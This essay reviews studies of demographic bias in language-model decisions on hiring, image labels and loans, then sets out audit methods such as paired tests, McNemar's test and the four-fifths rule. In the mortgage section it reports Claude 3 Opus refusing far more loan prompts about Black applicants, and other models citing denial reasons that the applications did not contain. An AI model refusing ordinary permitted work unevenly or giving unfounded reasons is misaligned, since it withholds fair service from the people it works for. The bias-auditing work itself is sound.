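A model can penalize the same weakness more in one group than in another even when the average gap between the groups' scores is zero. Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026), at the European freelancer marketplace Malt, found a small effect of this kind in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*. They used Gemini 2.0 Flash to score how well software developers fitted a project.

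The researchers created 10,800 freelancer profiles by combining every option for skills, experience, daily rate, reputation and other attributes. They used first names that suggested a European man, a European woman or an Arab man. They then paired each profile with each of 16 project briefs, which differed in features such as the size of the client and whether the work was remote. The resulting 172,800 pairs varied both the data (the profiles) and the description (the briefs).

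On average, the names made almost no difference. On a 10-point scale, a female name added 0.002 points and an Arabic name 0.001, and neither effect was statistically significant. The differences appeared when Hoffmann and colleagues looked at each criterion separately:

- An Arabic name cost a candidate 0.026 points if the profile matched the brief perfectly.
- Too little experience cost most candidates about 2.25 points, but it cost men with Arabic names 0.071 points less.
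- Having no reputation on the platform cost most candidates about 1.2 points, but it cost men with Arabic names 0.068 points more.

An inexperienced man with an Arabic name therefore scored 0.071 − 0.026 = 0.045 points higher than a European man with the same profile. One with enough experience but no reputation scored 0.026 + 0.068 = 0.094 points lower than his European counterpart. The direction of the gap depends on which weakness the man has, and an audit that averages over everyone would miss both effects.

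The results for women were also mixed. The model was stricter with them when they charged less than the client had offered, and more lenient when they charged more or lacked experience.

When the brief described the work as remote, women and men with Arabic names received slightly lower scores. The word "remote" names no group, and few people would think to check it for bias.

These effects are tiny compared with the penalty for inexperience, and they would change a decision only for someone very close to the cut-off. They also come from one model, prompted in French. Still, they show that precise criteria don't fully prevent bias, because the model applied even a requirement as clear as "five years of experience" slightly differently to different groups.

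Vaguer criteria probably leave more room for such differences. *FAIRE* (2025) changed the racial cues in CVs and had models score them on several criteria. It found racial gaps especially on subjective criteria, such as cultural fit and personal traits. However, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B scored the original CVs higher on average than every racially altered version, so some of the drop may come from the editing rather than from race.

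### A label that was missing

In the CLIP experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, the harm came from the lack of a label for children. The next table shows the share of people of each age who received a crime-related or non-human label, before and after the researchers added "child".

| Age | Without "child" | With "child" |
|---|---|---|
| 3–9 | 35.0% | 4.3% |
| 10–19 | 29.5% | 14.7% |
| 20–29 | 16.3% | 15.0% |
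| 30–39 | 13.9% | 13.4% |
| 40–49 | 18.5% | 18.2% |
| 50–59 | 19.1% | 18.6% |
| 60–69 | 16.2% | 15.5% |
| Over 70 | 10.4% | 9.4% |

A photograph of a seven-year-old boy does not closely match the text for a man of any race, so before the researchers added the label "child", an offensive label could probably outscore the others more easily. The addition barely changed the results for adults, who already had suitable labels and still received an offensive one between 9% and 19% of the time.

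The new label also did not remove the cause of the other gaps. With the original labels, CLIP gave a crime-related label to 16.5% of men and 9.8% of women. It gave a non-human label to about 14% of Black people, compared with less than 8% of every other racial group. Crime-related labels went to 24.9% of White people, 16.4% of Black people and 1.3% of East Asian people. A test that used only crime labels would have suggested a bias against White people and missed a particularly degrading one against Black people.

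CLIP dates from 2021, but newer image models have related problems. *When Pointing Becomes Profiling* (2026) tested a model in which a text prompt directs attention to part of an image. Each test image combined four people, one in each quarter, and the researchers rotated their positions so that position could not explain the result. A fair model would give each person 25% of its attention.

In two sets of images, prompts about crime drew more of the model's attention to Black people than prompts about occupations did. The people in the images were the same for both kinds of prompt, so the wording caused the difference. None of the more than two million phrases used to train the released model contained "criminal", "thief" or "terrorist". The model's associations with those words most likely came from parts that its developers had trained earlier on other data.

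Larger models don't reliably solve the problem. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) tested models with up to 109 billion parameters that answer questions about images, and found gaps between groups that were only weakly related to model size. The study did not test different label sets, so it doesn't show how much the wording contributes to these gaps.

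### Why studies disagree about who is favoured

Karvonen and Marks found that models favoured Black and female candidates. *Small Changes, Big Impact*, the test of anonymised CVs in Singapore, found that models favoured Chinese and Caucasian men. Both results can be right, because the studies differ in several ways that affect which groups the models favour.

The age of the model is one factor in which groups it favours. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) gave 14 models the same instructions and pairs of applications that differed only in the candidate's name. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, called back White candidates 2.12 points more often than Black candidates and men 1.92 points more often than women. None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured White candidates. Nine of them significantly favoured Black candidates, by up to 3.01 points, and most also favoured women.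 OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender.

Changes in how companies train models to follow human preferences could explain the reversal. Earlier evidence that such training strengthens a preference for female and Black candidates is consistent with this explanation. But Gao and colleagues had only one model from 2023, so the comparison between generations depends heavily on that model.

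A model can also favour women on one question and men on another. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, created male and female versions of 2,484 CVs and asked five models to estimate a salary. Each model answered both as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was 1% to 3% higher for men. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models were more likely to hire women but recommended lower pay for them.

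Part of the salary gap came from adjectives. Keita and colleagues described the men with words such as "decisive" and the women with words such as "empathetic". When they gave the male and female versions of 300 CVs the same adjectives, the male name, title and pronouns still raised the salary estimate in three of four models playing an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four playing a senior expert. The male adjectives raised it in every case. Agentic language can therefore matter in the CV as well as in the job posting.

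The format of the question can create a gap between groups without any real preference. *Beyond the Name* (2026) made 41,717 comparisons between pairs of CVs and found that forcing models to choose one candidate made one group's selection rate appear to be only 39% of the other's, a difference that came from the format and the order of the options. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) found that models forced to choose between equally qualified people picked women and Black candidates more often. It recommends letting a model decline to choose, since any choice between equals is arbitrary.

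Asking a model for reasons had opposite effects in two studies. In the company tests by Karvonen and Marks, brief reasoning reduced the gap, but the "top 10%" criterion brought it back. The Singapore study found that asking for an explanation may make bias worse. That study covered different ethnic groups and signalled them without names, so a model could have drawn on quite different associations.

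The wording of job descriptions may also help explain why some studies find a preference for men while many others find one for women. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) suggests this explanation and discusses a study in which postings for male-dominated fields emphasised leadership and technical skill, and ChatGPT repeated that emphasis when it judged candidates. The explanation is plausible, but to confirm it, a study would have to vary only the posting and keep the model, the candidates and the question the same. Most hiring audits instead keep the posting the same and vary the candidates.

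### Does vague wording only expose an existing bias?

An employer could argue that "polished" has no built-in connection to race, so any connection a model makes is the fault of its training rather than the employer's wording.

Good evidence supports part of this. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) examined 59 crime-related words in the captions of a large collection of training images. All but "felony" were linked more closely with men than with women, both in the captions and in CLIP. Kitahara and Yamaguchi found that agentic postings were closer than communal ones to words such as "he" and "son" in two models that turn text into vectors, though neither model rated the candidates. Karvonen and Marks greatly reduced the gaps by editing how models represent race and sex internally, which would be hard to explain if the company text alone caused the gaps.

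When a model accepts nearly everyone, even a strong preference for one group can produce only a small gap in acceptance rates. Meta's text made the models much more selective, so it may only have revealed a preference that the simple prompt had hidden.

A rough calculation suggests that greater selectivity explains only a small part of the increase in the gap between Black and White candidates' acceptance rates. It assumes that candidates' scores follow a bell curve, and that the model adds a fixed bonus to Black candidates' scores and accepts everyone above a cut-off. With the simple prompt, Mistral accepted 85.9% of White candidates and 87.9% of Black candidates, which implies a bonus of about 0.09 standard deviations. If the cut-off rose until only 33.9% of White candidates passed, as with the company text, the same bonus would let 37.4% of Black candidates pass, a gap of 3.5 points. The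 actual gap was 11.6 points, which implies a bonus of about 0.30 standard deviations. On these assumptions, the company text roughly tripled the preference for Black candidates.

A comparison that needs no assumptions about scores supports the same conclusion. With the simple prompt and one anti-bias instruction, Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 78.8% of White candidates and 79.3% of Black candidates. With Meta's text and another instruction, it accepted 78.3% and 85.8%. The acceptance rate for White candidates was about the same in both cases, but the gap between the groups was 0.5 percentage points with the simple prompt and 7.5 with Meta's text.

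In the job-seeker test, Black job seekers were 0.37 points *more* interested than White ones in the inclusive postings and 0.54 points *less* interested in the coded ones. If the wording only exposed one fixed preference in the model, the difference would not change sign. It is more accurate to think of a model as having many associations, some of which help a group and some of which hurt it, with the wording affecting which of them apply.

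The employer is therefore right that the associations come from training, but it still chose the text that brought them into the decision. With the same model and CV, a candidate may get an interview under one description and not under another. The employer can fairly say that it could not have known how its wording would affect decisions. Nothing in "Move fast" or "Build awesome things" would lead a reader to expect a wider gap between Black and White applicants, and deleting the phrases that did look relevant made no difference.

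## What do tests on loan applications show?

Most tests of bias in lending change something about the applicant, such as race or neighbourhood, or change the format of the applicant's record. Many give no definition of a good borrower, and the rest use the same one throughout, so they can't show how much a biased class description adds to the gap between groups.

These tests can still show whether a model reacts to an applicant's group, which it must do before a sentence such as "men usually repay" can affect men and women differently. They also measure the gap between groups when the description is neutral or nearly empty, which is the baseline needed to measure the effect of a biased description.

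### The same application in two neighbourhoods

*Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether language models judge a mortgage application differently when the home is in a different neighbourhood. (The lead author is not the Agarwal who tested CLIP.) The study used real applications from 2023 that US lenders had reported under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act. All came from census tracts (small areas used for population statistics) where a large share of residents were Black, Hispanic or Asian.

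For each application, the researchers looked for a mostly White tract in the same metropolitan area with a similar income level. They then made a second version of the application that used that tract's figures but kept the applicant's income, loan amount, debts and other details the same. Applications from California, Georgia, Illinois, New York and Texas produced 8,373 matched pairs.

The prompt asked the model to approve or deny the loan and to choose from nine standard reasons if it denied it. It gave no rule for deciding who should get a loan, so the class description was little more than the words "approve" and "deny". Four small open models judged both versions of every application under four prompts, three of which added an anti-bias instruction:

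8,373 pairs × 2 versions × 4 prompts × 4 models = 267,936 evaluations

The next table shows the results for the baseline prompt, which had no anti-bias instruction. The first two columns of figures are for Hispanic tracts in New York and the White tracts matched with them. The last two cover all 15 combinations of state and group.

| Model | Denied, Hispanic tract | Denied, White tract | Average gap in points | Significant gaps (of 15) |
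|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.7% | 34.0% | 12.0 | 15 |
| Llama-Open-Finance-8B | 50.4% | 37.3% | 8.8 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.0% | 54.2% | 4.1 | 11 |
| Mistral-7B | 20.9% | 20.9% | 0.6 | 2 |

Llama-3.1-8B had the largest gap, 20.6 percentage points in New York. Across the 373 pairs in that group, the model denied about 77 more applications when the home was in a Hispanic tract, though the applicants were the same people. Llama-Open-Finance-8B, a version of the same model with extra training on finance, had a smaller average gap, but the training didn't eliminate it.

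### Different reasons for the same refusal

Mistral's decisions alone look almost fair, but the reasons it gave for denials differed between minority and White tracts. When it denied both versions of a New York application, it gave an average of 3.47 reasons if the home was in a Hispanic tract and 2.56 if it was in the matched White tract. It included the reason "Other" in 51.3% of the denials for Hispanic tracts and 7.7% of those for White tracts. These percentages come from at most 78 pairs, because Mistral denied only about a fifth of the New York applications. However, it also chose "Other" significantly more often for minority tracts in 11 of the 15 combinations of state and group.

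An applicant who learns that her debts are too high can pay some off or show that the bank has the wrong figure, but she can't fix or dispute a reason listed only as "Other". Two applicants can therefore receive the same decision but have quite different chances of succeeding next time.

Some of the reasons the models gave for denials had no basis in the application. The prompt contained no credit history, but Llama-Open-Finance-8B cited it in 57.9% of denials for Hispanic tracts in Illinois and 49.6% for the matched White tracts. Llama-3.1-8B cited collateral (the property that secures the loan) in 39.7% of denials for Hispanic tracts in New York and 25.4% for White ones. The size of the loan relative to the property's value was the same in both versions.

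Agarwal and colleagues also compared the model's reasons with the real lenders' reasons using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of reasons on both lists divided by the number of distinct reasons across the two lists. If the lender cited collateral and credit history, and the model cited collateral, insufficient cash and "Other", the lists share one of four distinct reasons, so the similarity is 0.25. The study's averages ranged from 0.21 to 0.40.

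For three of the models, the overlap was slightly lower for the minority-tract version, even though the lender had seen that version. The lender had therefore not given most of the extra reasons that the models gave for minority tracts. The models probably drew on associations from their training, since the prompt included no criteria that could have suggested these reasons.

### What limits the neighbourhood results

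Agarwal and colleagues' prompt included a line labelled "Tract minority population", followed by a percentage. The models therefore did not have to infer a neighbourhood's racial makeup from an address, even though the researchers describe the neighbourhood as a proxy for race. The figure was also hard to ignore, because the prompt gave only eight facts about each application, two of which were the same for everyone, and left out the applicant's credit score and savings. The researchers acknowledge that the lack of information may have made the models rely more on the neighbourhood. Their results are better evidence of how models respond when told an area's racial makeup than of how they respond to an ordinary postcode.

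Lenders had denied all the source applications, so there are no repayment records for calculating a true-positive gap. The denial gap might also be smaller among ordinary applicants, because many of them would have strong enough finances for a model to approve them in either neighbourhood.

The matched tracts could also differ slightly in income, which may account for a little of the gap. The models had only 7 to 8 billion parameters, and a lender would probably use a larger one.

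### When the record states the applicant's race

Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, told models the applicant's race instead of the neighbourhood's racial makeup. They took 1,000 real mortgage applications from 2022 and made six versions of each, combining two races (Black and white) with three credit scores (640, 715 and 790). GPT-4 Turbo recommended whether to approve each loan and what interest rate to charge. The prompt included the question "Should this loan be approved?" but no criteria.

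In the August 2025 revision of the paper, Black applicants received approval 8.5 percentage points less often than white applicants with the same finances. Their recommended interest rates were 0.35 percentage points higher. Because the experiment also varied credit scores, the researchers could express the approval gap in those terms. An extra 61 points on the credit score raised the approval rate by 4.3 points, so the effect of race was equivalent to:

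8.5 / 4.3 × 61 ≈ 120 credit-score points

That figure is for GPT-4 Turbo, and the average across the models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI was about 52 points.

The gap was wider for weaker applications. At a credit score of 654, GPT-4 Turbo approved Black applicants 13.3 percentage points less often and charged them interest rates about 0.47 percentage points higher. On an average loan of $334,000, the higher rate would cost a Black borrower around $35,700 in extra interest over 30 years.

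As with Mistral's reasons, testing approvals alone would have missed some of the bias. The smaller of two Llama 3 models approved every application, so it had no approval gap, but it recommended higher interest rates for Black applicants, as did the other seven models. Claude 3 Opus often refused to answer when the applicant was Black. It responded to 74% of those prompts, compared with nearly all the prompts about white applicants. When it did answer, its approval rate was 9.8 percentage points lower for Black applicants.

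A lender would not normally tell a model the applicant's race, so Bowen and colleagues repeated the test with weaker signals:

| Signal of race | Approval gap in points | Interest-rate gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Race stated | 8.5 | 0.35 |
| Name | 1.3 | 0.10 |
| City | Not significant | 0.06 |

The gaps from names are 15% to 29% as large as those from stated race. Names and cities may also suggest income or class, so even these smaller gaps may not be entirely due to race.

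Slides by Bowen, Price and colleagues (2026), *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, contain evidence that race did not help the model predict who would repay. They cover 1,000 loans that lenders had approved, with records of whether borrowers later fell behind on their payments. Black and white borrowers fell behind about equally often. When GPT-4 Turbo was not given borrowers' race, its interest rates for the two groups were about the same after the researchers adjusted for credit score, debts and loan-to-value ratio. When it was given their race, its interest rates were 0.43 percentage points higher for Black borrowers after the same adjustment.

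The model could therefore price the loans without race, and adding race introduced a gap that the repayment records did not support. Since the prompt contained no statement about Black or white borrowers, the link between race and risk must have come from the model itself. A class description that made the same link could widen the gap, or it might have little added effect.

GPT-4 Turbo is an old model, however, and adding a sentence that told it to use no bias eliminated the racial approval gap. Such instructions had mixed results in the neighbourhood test.

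### Gaps that shrink or reverse

More recent tests often find a smaller gap, or one in the other direction. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) tested an open model on mortgage applications with names that suggested Black or White applicants. It found that the names did not affect the model's decisions, although the title refers to bias that remained inside the model.

*AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) tested hiring, lending and medical triage with sets of six applications that differed only in the name, which suggested a White, Black or Hispanic man or woman. The only consistent differences between groups were in hiring, where White men's names received the lowest scores. The researchers also varied the instructions, for example by asking the model to reason first or to imagine a debate between an advocate and a sceptic. None of the instructions changed the criteria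 for a loan.

*White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* (2026) gives its overall result in the title. One of its three prompts was a request to score a $10,000 loan application, and it included the applicant's race, sex, age group, education and type of citizenship.

The direction of a gap can also depend on the text around the application. In *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, Cook and Kazinnik (2025) compared a simple prompt with an expanded one. Their prompts also gave the race of the loan officer the model was playing. The table shows the average interest rates the model Command-R gave when the officer was white.

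| Prompt | White applicant | Black applicant | Extra cost for Black applicant, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, race stated | 3.44% | 3.86% | 0.42 |
| Expanded, race stated | 5.46% | 4.66% | −0.80 |
| Simple, race implied | 4.25% | 4.42% | 0.17 |
| Expanded, race implied | 4.54% | 4.44% | −0.10 |

When the prompt stated race, switching to the expanded version changed the gap by 1.22 percentage points and reversed its direction. This is the closest any lending result comes to showing an effect of class descriptions. But the test compared whole prompts, so we can't tell which words reversed the gap, or whether any of them concerned what makes a good borrower.

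The effect of a biased policy is hard to predict because the direction of the gap differs between models. A sentence that favours white borrowers might widen an existing gap in one model and cancel an opposite gap in another. A bank would need to test the policy with the model it planned to use.

### One row, written as a list or a sentence

In *Accept or Deny?*, Azime, Kanubala and colleagues (2025) took loan records from Ghana, Germany and the United States and wrote each applicant's data in several formats, including a list ("age: 32, sex: female, loan duration: 48 months") and a sentence ("A 32-year-old female is applying for a loan for 48 months"). The task was always to predict whether the person was likely to repay.

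No format was best for every model and country. On the Ghanaian data, LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct had its highest F1 with the sentence format. On the German data, models trained for finance did best with simple lists or a series of short sentences. Azime and colleagues conclude that natural-language formats sometimes raised F1 but also widened the gaps between men and women.

They plot the gender gaps for all the formats but give exact figures only for JSON, the default, which resembles the list. Each cell in the next table contains the approval-rate gap, then the true-positive gap, in percentage points. Positive figures mean worse results for women.

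| Classifier | Germany | Ghana | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinMA-7B-full (trained for finance) | 13, 16 | 3, 6 | 0, 0 |
| Gemma-2-9b-it | 1, 1 | 3, 4 | −4, 13 |
| Gemma-2-27b-it | −1, −2 | 0, 2 | 4, 17 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Logistic regression | −3, −8 | −4, 5 | −2, −1 |
| Random guesses | 15, 38 | 2, −3 | 4, 35 |

The random guesses in the bottom row cannot depend on an applicant's sex, yet their true-positive gaps in Germany and the United States are at least twice as large as any language model's. Such gaps must come from chance or an error in the calculation, which is a reason to doubt the other rows too. The datasets had between 614 and 1,451 applications, and the researchers set aside only a fifth of each for testing. The figures for FinMA and Gemma are therefore weak evidence of bias against women.

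LLaMA-3-8B's zeros are not good evidence of fairness either, because Azime and colleagues found that models without worked examples often gave every applicant the same answer. This problem also appeared in an early lending study, *Confronting LLMs with Traditional ML* (Liu, Gautam and colleagues, 2023), where GPT-3.5 called almost every applicant in the same German data a good risk. The gender gaps were close to zero, but accuracy was only about 50%.

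With the JSON format, none of the language models matched logistic regression, a simple statistical method, on F1. On the US data, an analysis of which words influenced the models pointed to the loan's identification number, which should be irrelevant to whether someone repays. The researchers consider that analysis inconclusive, but a bank that saw the same pattern would have good reason not to use the model.

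*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) tested the effect of phrasing on far more cases, though they were consumers' complaints to financial companies, not loan applications. Two language models, instructed to keep the facts the same, rewrote each complaint in 36 styles, such as that of an older, college-educated person. Three systems then decided what remedy each complaint deserved. In a final test on 1,000 complaints, the rates at which groups received money differed by no more than 0.5 percentage points.

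Two versions of the same complaint led to different decisions about money 2.6% to 6.3% of the time. Most of these changes did not consistently favour one group. A researcher who rewords a loan application or credit policy should therefore expect some decisions to change even if the new wording is harmless.

### The missing test of a written credit policy

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have changed a written credit policy, kept the applicants the same and measured the gap between groups. Chen and colleagues came close when they varied their instructions for credit-assessment code, but those instructions concerned which columns the code should use, not what makes someone a good borrower.

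*LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (Voboril, 2026) describes a prototype at Erste Bank in Austria that uses Claude Opus 4.8 to check applications against the bank's written corporate lending policy. The model extracted checkable rules from the policy's 90 paragraphs, then checked 11 real applications against 36 of these rules, one rule at a time. It correctly marked 11 of the 13 policy exceptions that the bank already knew about.

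The borrowers were companies, and Voboril did not test for gaps between groups. If a bank used the design for consumer loans, bias could enter when the model rewrites each paragraph as a summary, a detailed description and an example, because the later check relies on that rewritten rule. A neutral paragraph could become a slanted rule before the system looks at any applicant. The bank's staff can read and correct the rules first, but they might overlook a subtle change.

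Even an accurate rule can contain a term that the model interprets in a biased way. *MortarBench* (2026) asked seven models to identify transfers of foreign origin in mortgage applicants' records. The models labeled transfers from people with common English names as foreign in origin 15.7% of the time. For non-English names, the rate was an average of 58.3 percentage points higher. The test varied the names but not the criterion, so it doesn't show whether a more precise phrase, such as "sent from a bank account outside the country", would have narrowed the gap.

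The smallest useful experiment on a written credit policy would need one model, 1,000 loan applications and three versions of the policy:

1. "Applicants with a steady salary and no missed payments usually repay."
2. "People who earn a regular salary and have always paid on time usually repay."
3. "Men with a steady salary and no missed payments usually repay."

Each application would have a male and a female version with identical finances, and the model would judge both under every policy. That makes 1,000 × 2 × 3 = 6,000 decisions, the same number as in the main experiment by Bowen and colleagues.

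The second policy shows how much the gap moves when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't. Suppose the approval-rate gap in favour of men is 2 percentage points with the first policy, 3 with the second and 11 with the third. The description effect of the sentence about men is then 11 − 2 = 9 points, compared with 1 point for the harmless rewording. If the second policy had also moved the gap by 9 points, the result would be little evidence that the word "men" mattered.

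Many of the applications should be close to the cut-off, since a model that approves everyone will have no gap under any policy. Some should come from borrowers whose later payments are on record, so the researchers can calculate the true-positive gap. Once the basic test works, they could replace "men" with a proxy, such as a college or a neighbourhood, and include it in the applications.

Cost is unlikely to be an obstacle to running these tests. Morla and colleagues collected 7,909 decisions from four models and report that their benchmark costs less than $10 per model to run.

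## How can the effect of the description be measured?

To measure the effect of a suspect clause, a tester has to vary both the description and the applicant's group in the same experiment, as in the credit-policy test outlined earlier. With two versions of the description and two of each application, the model classifies every case four times, which lets the tester separate the clause's effect from any bias the model already had.

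In an invented example, a lender makes a male and a female version of each of 1,000 applications. A neutral text describes good borrowers by salary and payment history, and a suspect text adds a clause about men.

| Text | Male versions approved | Female versions approved | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 600 | 590 | 1 |
| Suspect | 640 | 520 | 12 |
| Change | +40 | −70 | 11 |

The approval-rate gap grows from 1 point to 12, so the description effect is 11 points. The clause raises the men's approval rate by 4 points and lowers the women's by 7, so most of the effect comes from fewer women being approved.

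Comparing two versions of an application works only if they differ in nothing but sex, but Keita and colleagues also changed adjectives. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had language models write pairs of applications that differed in one attribute. A quality check for edits that also changed something else removed 42% of the attributes they had planned to test.

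### McNemar's test

The approval totals hide how often the model treated the two versions of an application differently. Suppose the pairs divide like this:

| Result for the pair | Neutral text | Suspect text |
|---|---|---|
| Both versions approved | 555 | 490 |
| Only the male version approved | 45 | 150 |
| Only the female version approved | 35 | 30 |
| Neither version approved | 365 | 330 |

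McNemar's test uses only the pairs with different decisions. If sex made no difference, about half of those pairs should favour the man and half the woman. With b pairs favouring the man and c favouring the woman, the statistic for the suspect text is:

(b − c)² / (b + c) = (150 − 30)² / 180 = 80

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 only about 5% of the time, so a value of 80 practically rules out chance. For the neutral text the statistic is 10²/80 = 1.25, which chance could easily produce.

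A small gap can produce a large statistic if there are many pairs. With 10,000 pairs and the same share of disagreements, a gap of only 3.8 points would also give a value of 80.

McNemar's test also does not test the effect of the description, because it is applied to one text at a time. Finding a significant gap under one text and a non-significant gap under the other does not show that the description changed the gap, since the two statistics could be 3.9 and 3.7, on either side of the significance cutoff. Kitahara and Yamaguchi left this question open for women and men, but they made the right kind of comparison for race and sex combined. For each model and posting, they subtracted the man's score from the woman's, then checked whether the differences varied by race. They found no evidence that they did.

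For the loan example, the tester can calculate one number for each application:

d = (male − female under the suspect text) − (male − female under the neutral text)

An approval counts as 1 and a refusal as 0. If the model's only refusal is of the female version under the suspect text, d is (1 − 0) − (1 − 1) = 1. The description effect is the average of d over all the applications, which is 0.11, or 11 percentage points. If disagreements under one text are unrelated to disagreements under the other, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 8 to 14 points. With only 100 pairs, it would run from about 1 to 21 points.

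### The four-fifths rule

US regulators use the four-fifths rule as a rough screen for discrimination in hiring. The rule divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate and treats a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign. In the loan example, the ratio under the suspect text is 520/640 = 0.81, which passes. An auditor who used only this rule would therefore not flag the clause, even though it reduces women's approvals by 70 per 1,000 applications.

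The ratio depends heavily on the share of applicants the lender approves overall. A gap of 12 percentage points gives a ratio of 0.87 if the approval rates are 90% and 78%, but 0.60 if they are 30% and 18%.

The rule also doesn't account for chance, so small samples can easily trigger it. Morla and colleagues calculated the ratio for 34 combinations of model, type of decision and prompt, and one ratio, 0.774, fell below the threshold. In that case, the model selected 50.0% of applications with names suggesting White men and 64.6% of those with names suggesting Black women. The rates came from only 24 profiles, and the researchers treat the result as a reason to look further, not as a finding of discrimination.

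Nor does the ratio identify a cause, and a lender that passes with 0.81 could still face a claim of disparate treatment.

### Removing one explanation at a time

A description may contain ten explanations, and a gap of 12 points doesn't reveal which of them is responsible. The tester can remove one at a time and run the same pairs again:

effect of one explanation = gap with all explanations − gap without that one

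Testing 1,000 pairs with the full description, then again with each of ten explanations removed in turn, takes 11 × 2,000 = 22,000 decisions. No published study appears to have used this method to measure changes in group gaps, but researchers use the same idea to check whether their results depend on a single name. Morla and colleagues dropped each of 30 first names in turn. In hiring, the average spread between groups changed by up to 3.29 points on a 100-point scale, which is large compared with some of the spreads they measured.

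Removing one explanation at a time can fail when two of them do the same work. Suppose a description includes both "men usually repay" and "applicants who support a wife usually repay":

| Description | Gap in points |
|---|---|
| All explanations | 12 |
| Without "men usually repay" | 11 |
| Without "applicants who support a wife usually repay" | 11 |
| Without either | 1 |

Each explanation seems to contribute only 1 point, though together they contribute 11. The tester should therefore also start with both removed and add them back one at a time. Each explanation adds 10 points when it is added first and 1 point when it is added second, so its average contribution is 5.5 points. The two averages add up to the full 11 points.

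Removing an explanation can also change how much the remaining ones influence the decision, because ExEnt then averages over fewer scores and TALC learns new weights. For a prompted language model, the tester can replace the explanation with a neutral one of similar length, so that the result can't be due to a shorter prompt.

### Adding the right answers

Approval rates alone don't show whether the people who lost loans would have repaid them. Suppose the lender's repayment records show that 700 of the 1,000 applications came from people who repaid.

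| Versions approved | Neutral text | Suspect text |
|---|---|---|
| Male, would repay (of 700) | 539 | 560 |
| Female, would repay (of 700) | 532 | 462 |
| Male, would not repay (of 300) | 61 | 80 |
| Female, would not repay (of 300) | 58 | 58 |

The true-positive gap grows from 1 point to 14, which is more than the approval-rate gap grows. All 70 approvals that women lose are for applicants who repaid. Of the 40 approvals that men gain, 19 are for applicants who didn't repay. The clause is therefore bad for the lender as well as for women. This calculation assumes that changing the sex on an application doesn't change whether the applicant would have repaid.

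Without such records, researchers can build cases with a known answer. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* started from real job postings and had language models write a CV that met every requirement. The models then made weaker versions by removing one to three requirements and stronger versions by adding one to three preferred qualifications. When the CVs differed by one qualification, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better candidate 87% or 93% of the time, depending on which model had written the CVs. When they differed by three, it chose correctly 99% of the time.

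When one candidate was better, the nine models in the study overrated candidates of different races and sexes at similar rates. Error rates differed more between groups when the candidates were equally qualified and the correct response was to choose neither. When an award or membership revealed race and sex, the models wrongly picked White men 14% of the time and other groups 24% of the time on average. This difference is another reason to include many close cases.

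This method can't detect an unfair requirement in the posting, because the posting determines who counts as better qualified. If the posting asked for "a polished professional style", a CV without that quality would be weaker by definition. To test the requirement, the employer needs evidence from outside the posting, such as later job performance.

### Separating qualifications from other routes

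Matched pairs can also miss the effect of a clause about a trait that is more common in one group. For example, the male and female versions of an application show the same career breaks, so the clause "applicants with no career breaks usually repay" may produce no gap between them. But if women in the actual pool have taken more career breaks, the clause will lead to more refusals for women.

To detect this, the tester has to use both texts to score a realistic population and work out how sex affects the scores. One method is causal path analysis, which Yu and colleagues used to separate the direct, qualification and proxy effects on CV scores. It estimates what scores would be if men had the same qualifications and proxies as women.

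Suppose the average score is 66 for men and 60 for women, and it would be 61 for men who had women's qualifications and proxies:

total effect = 66 − 60 = 6

direct effect = 61 − 60 = 1

effect through qualifications and proxies = 66 − 61 = 5

The last 5 points still need to be divided between qualifications and proxies, and the split can depend on which factor changes first. Suppose that giving these men their own qualifications first raises the average from 61 to 64.5, a gain of 3.5 points. Giving them their own proxies first raises it to 63.5, so qualifications then add only 2.5. Yu and colleagues average the two orders, which gives 3 points for qualifications and 2 for proxies.

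To apply this to a class description, a tester would repeat the analysis with the neutral and suspect texts and compare each part. A clause about men should mainly increase the direct effect, while a clause about career breaks should increase the effect through work history. The lender would then have to justify the career-break clause as a measure of credit risk. Yu and colleagues did not compare descriptions in this way.

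The method depends on good measurements of the CV's contents. In 49 of 80 cases where the CV did not state sex or race, Yu and colleagues still found a direct effect. They conclude that the models inferred these attributes from clues such as names. But a model given only a CV can respond to sex only through something in the CV, so part of the "direct" effect may come from clues that they recorded too coarsely. They have not yet checked whether their method recovers a bias that they plant themselves.

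### Why the reasons need a separate test

The mortgage audit by Agarwal and colleagues showed that a model can make the same decision about two versions of an application but give different reasons. The researchers compared reasons only when the model had refused both versions, so each comparison involved the same applicant.

Agarwal and colleagues applied McNemar's test to each reason, counting the pairs in which the model gave that reason for only one version. A tester comparing two descriptions should use only applications that the model refused in both versions under both descriptions. Otherwise, the suspect text could change the reasons simply by changing which applicants the model refuses.

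A protected attribute can also change a decision without appearing in the model's stated reasons, as Karvonen and Marks found in hiring. Arcuschin and colleagues gave seven models loan, hiring and university applications and varied one attribute at a time. They flagged an attribute if it significantly changed decisions but the model cited it in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

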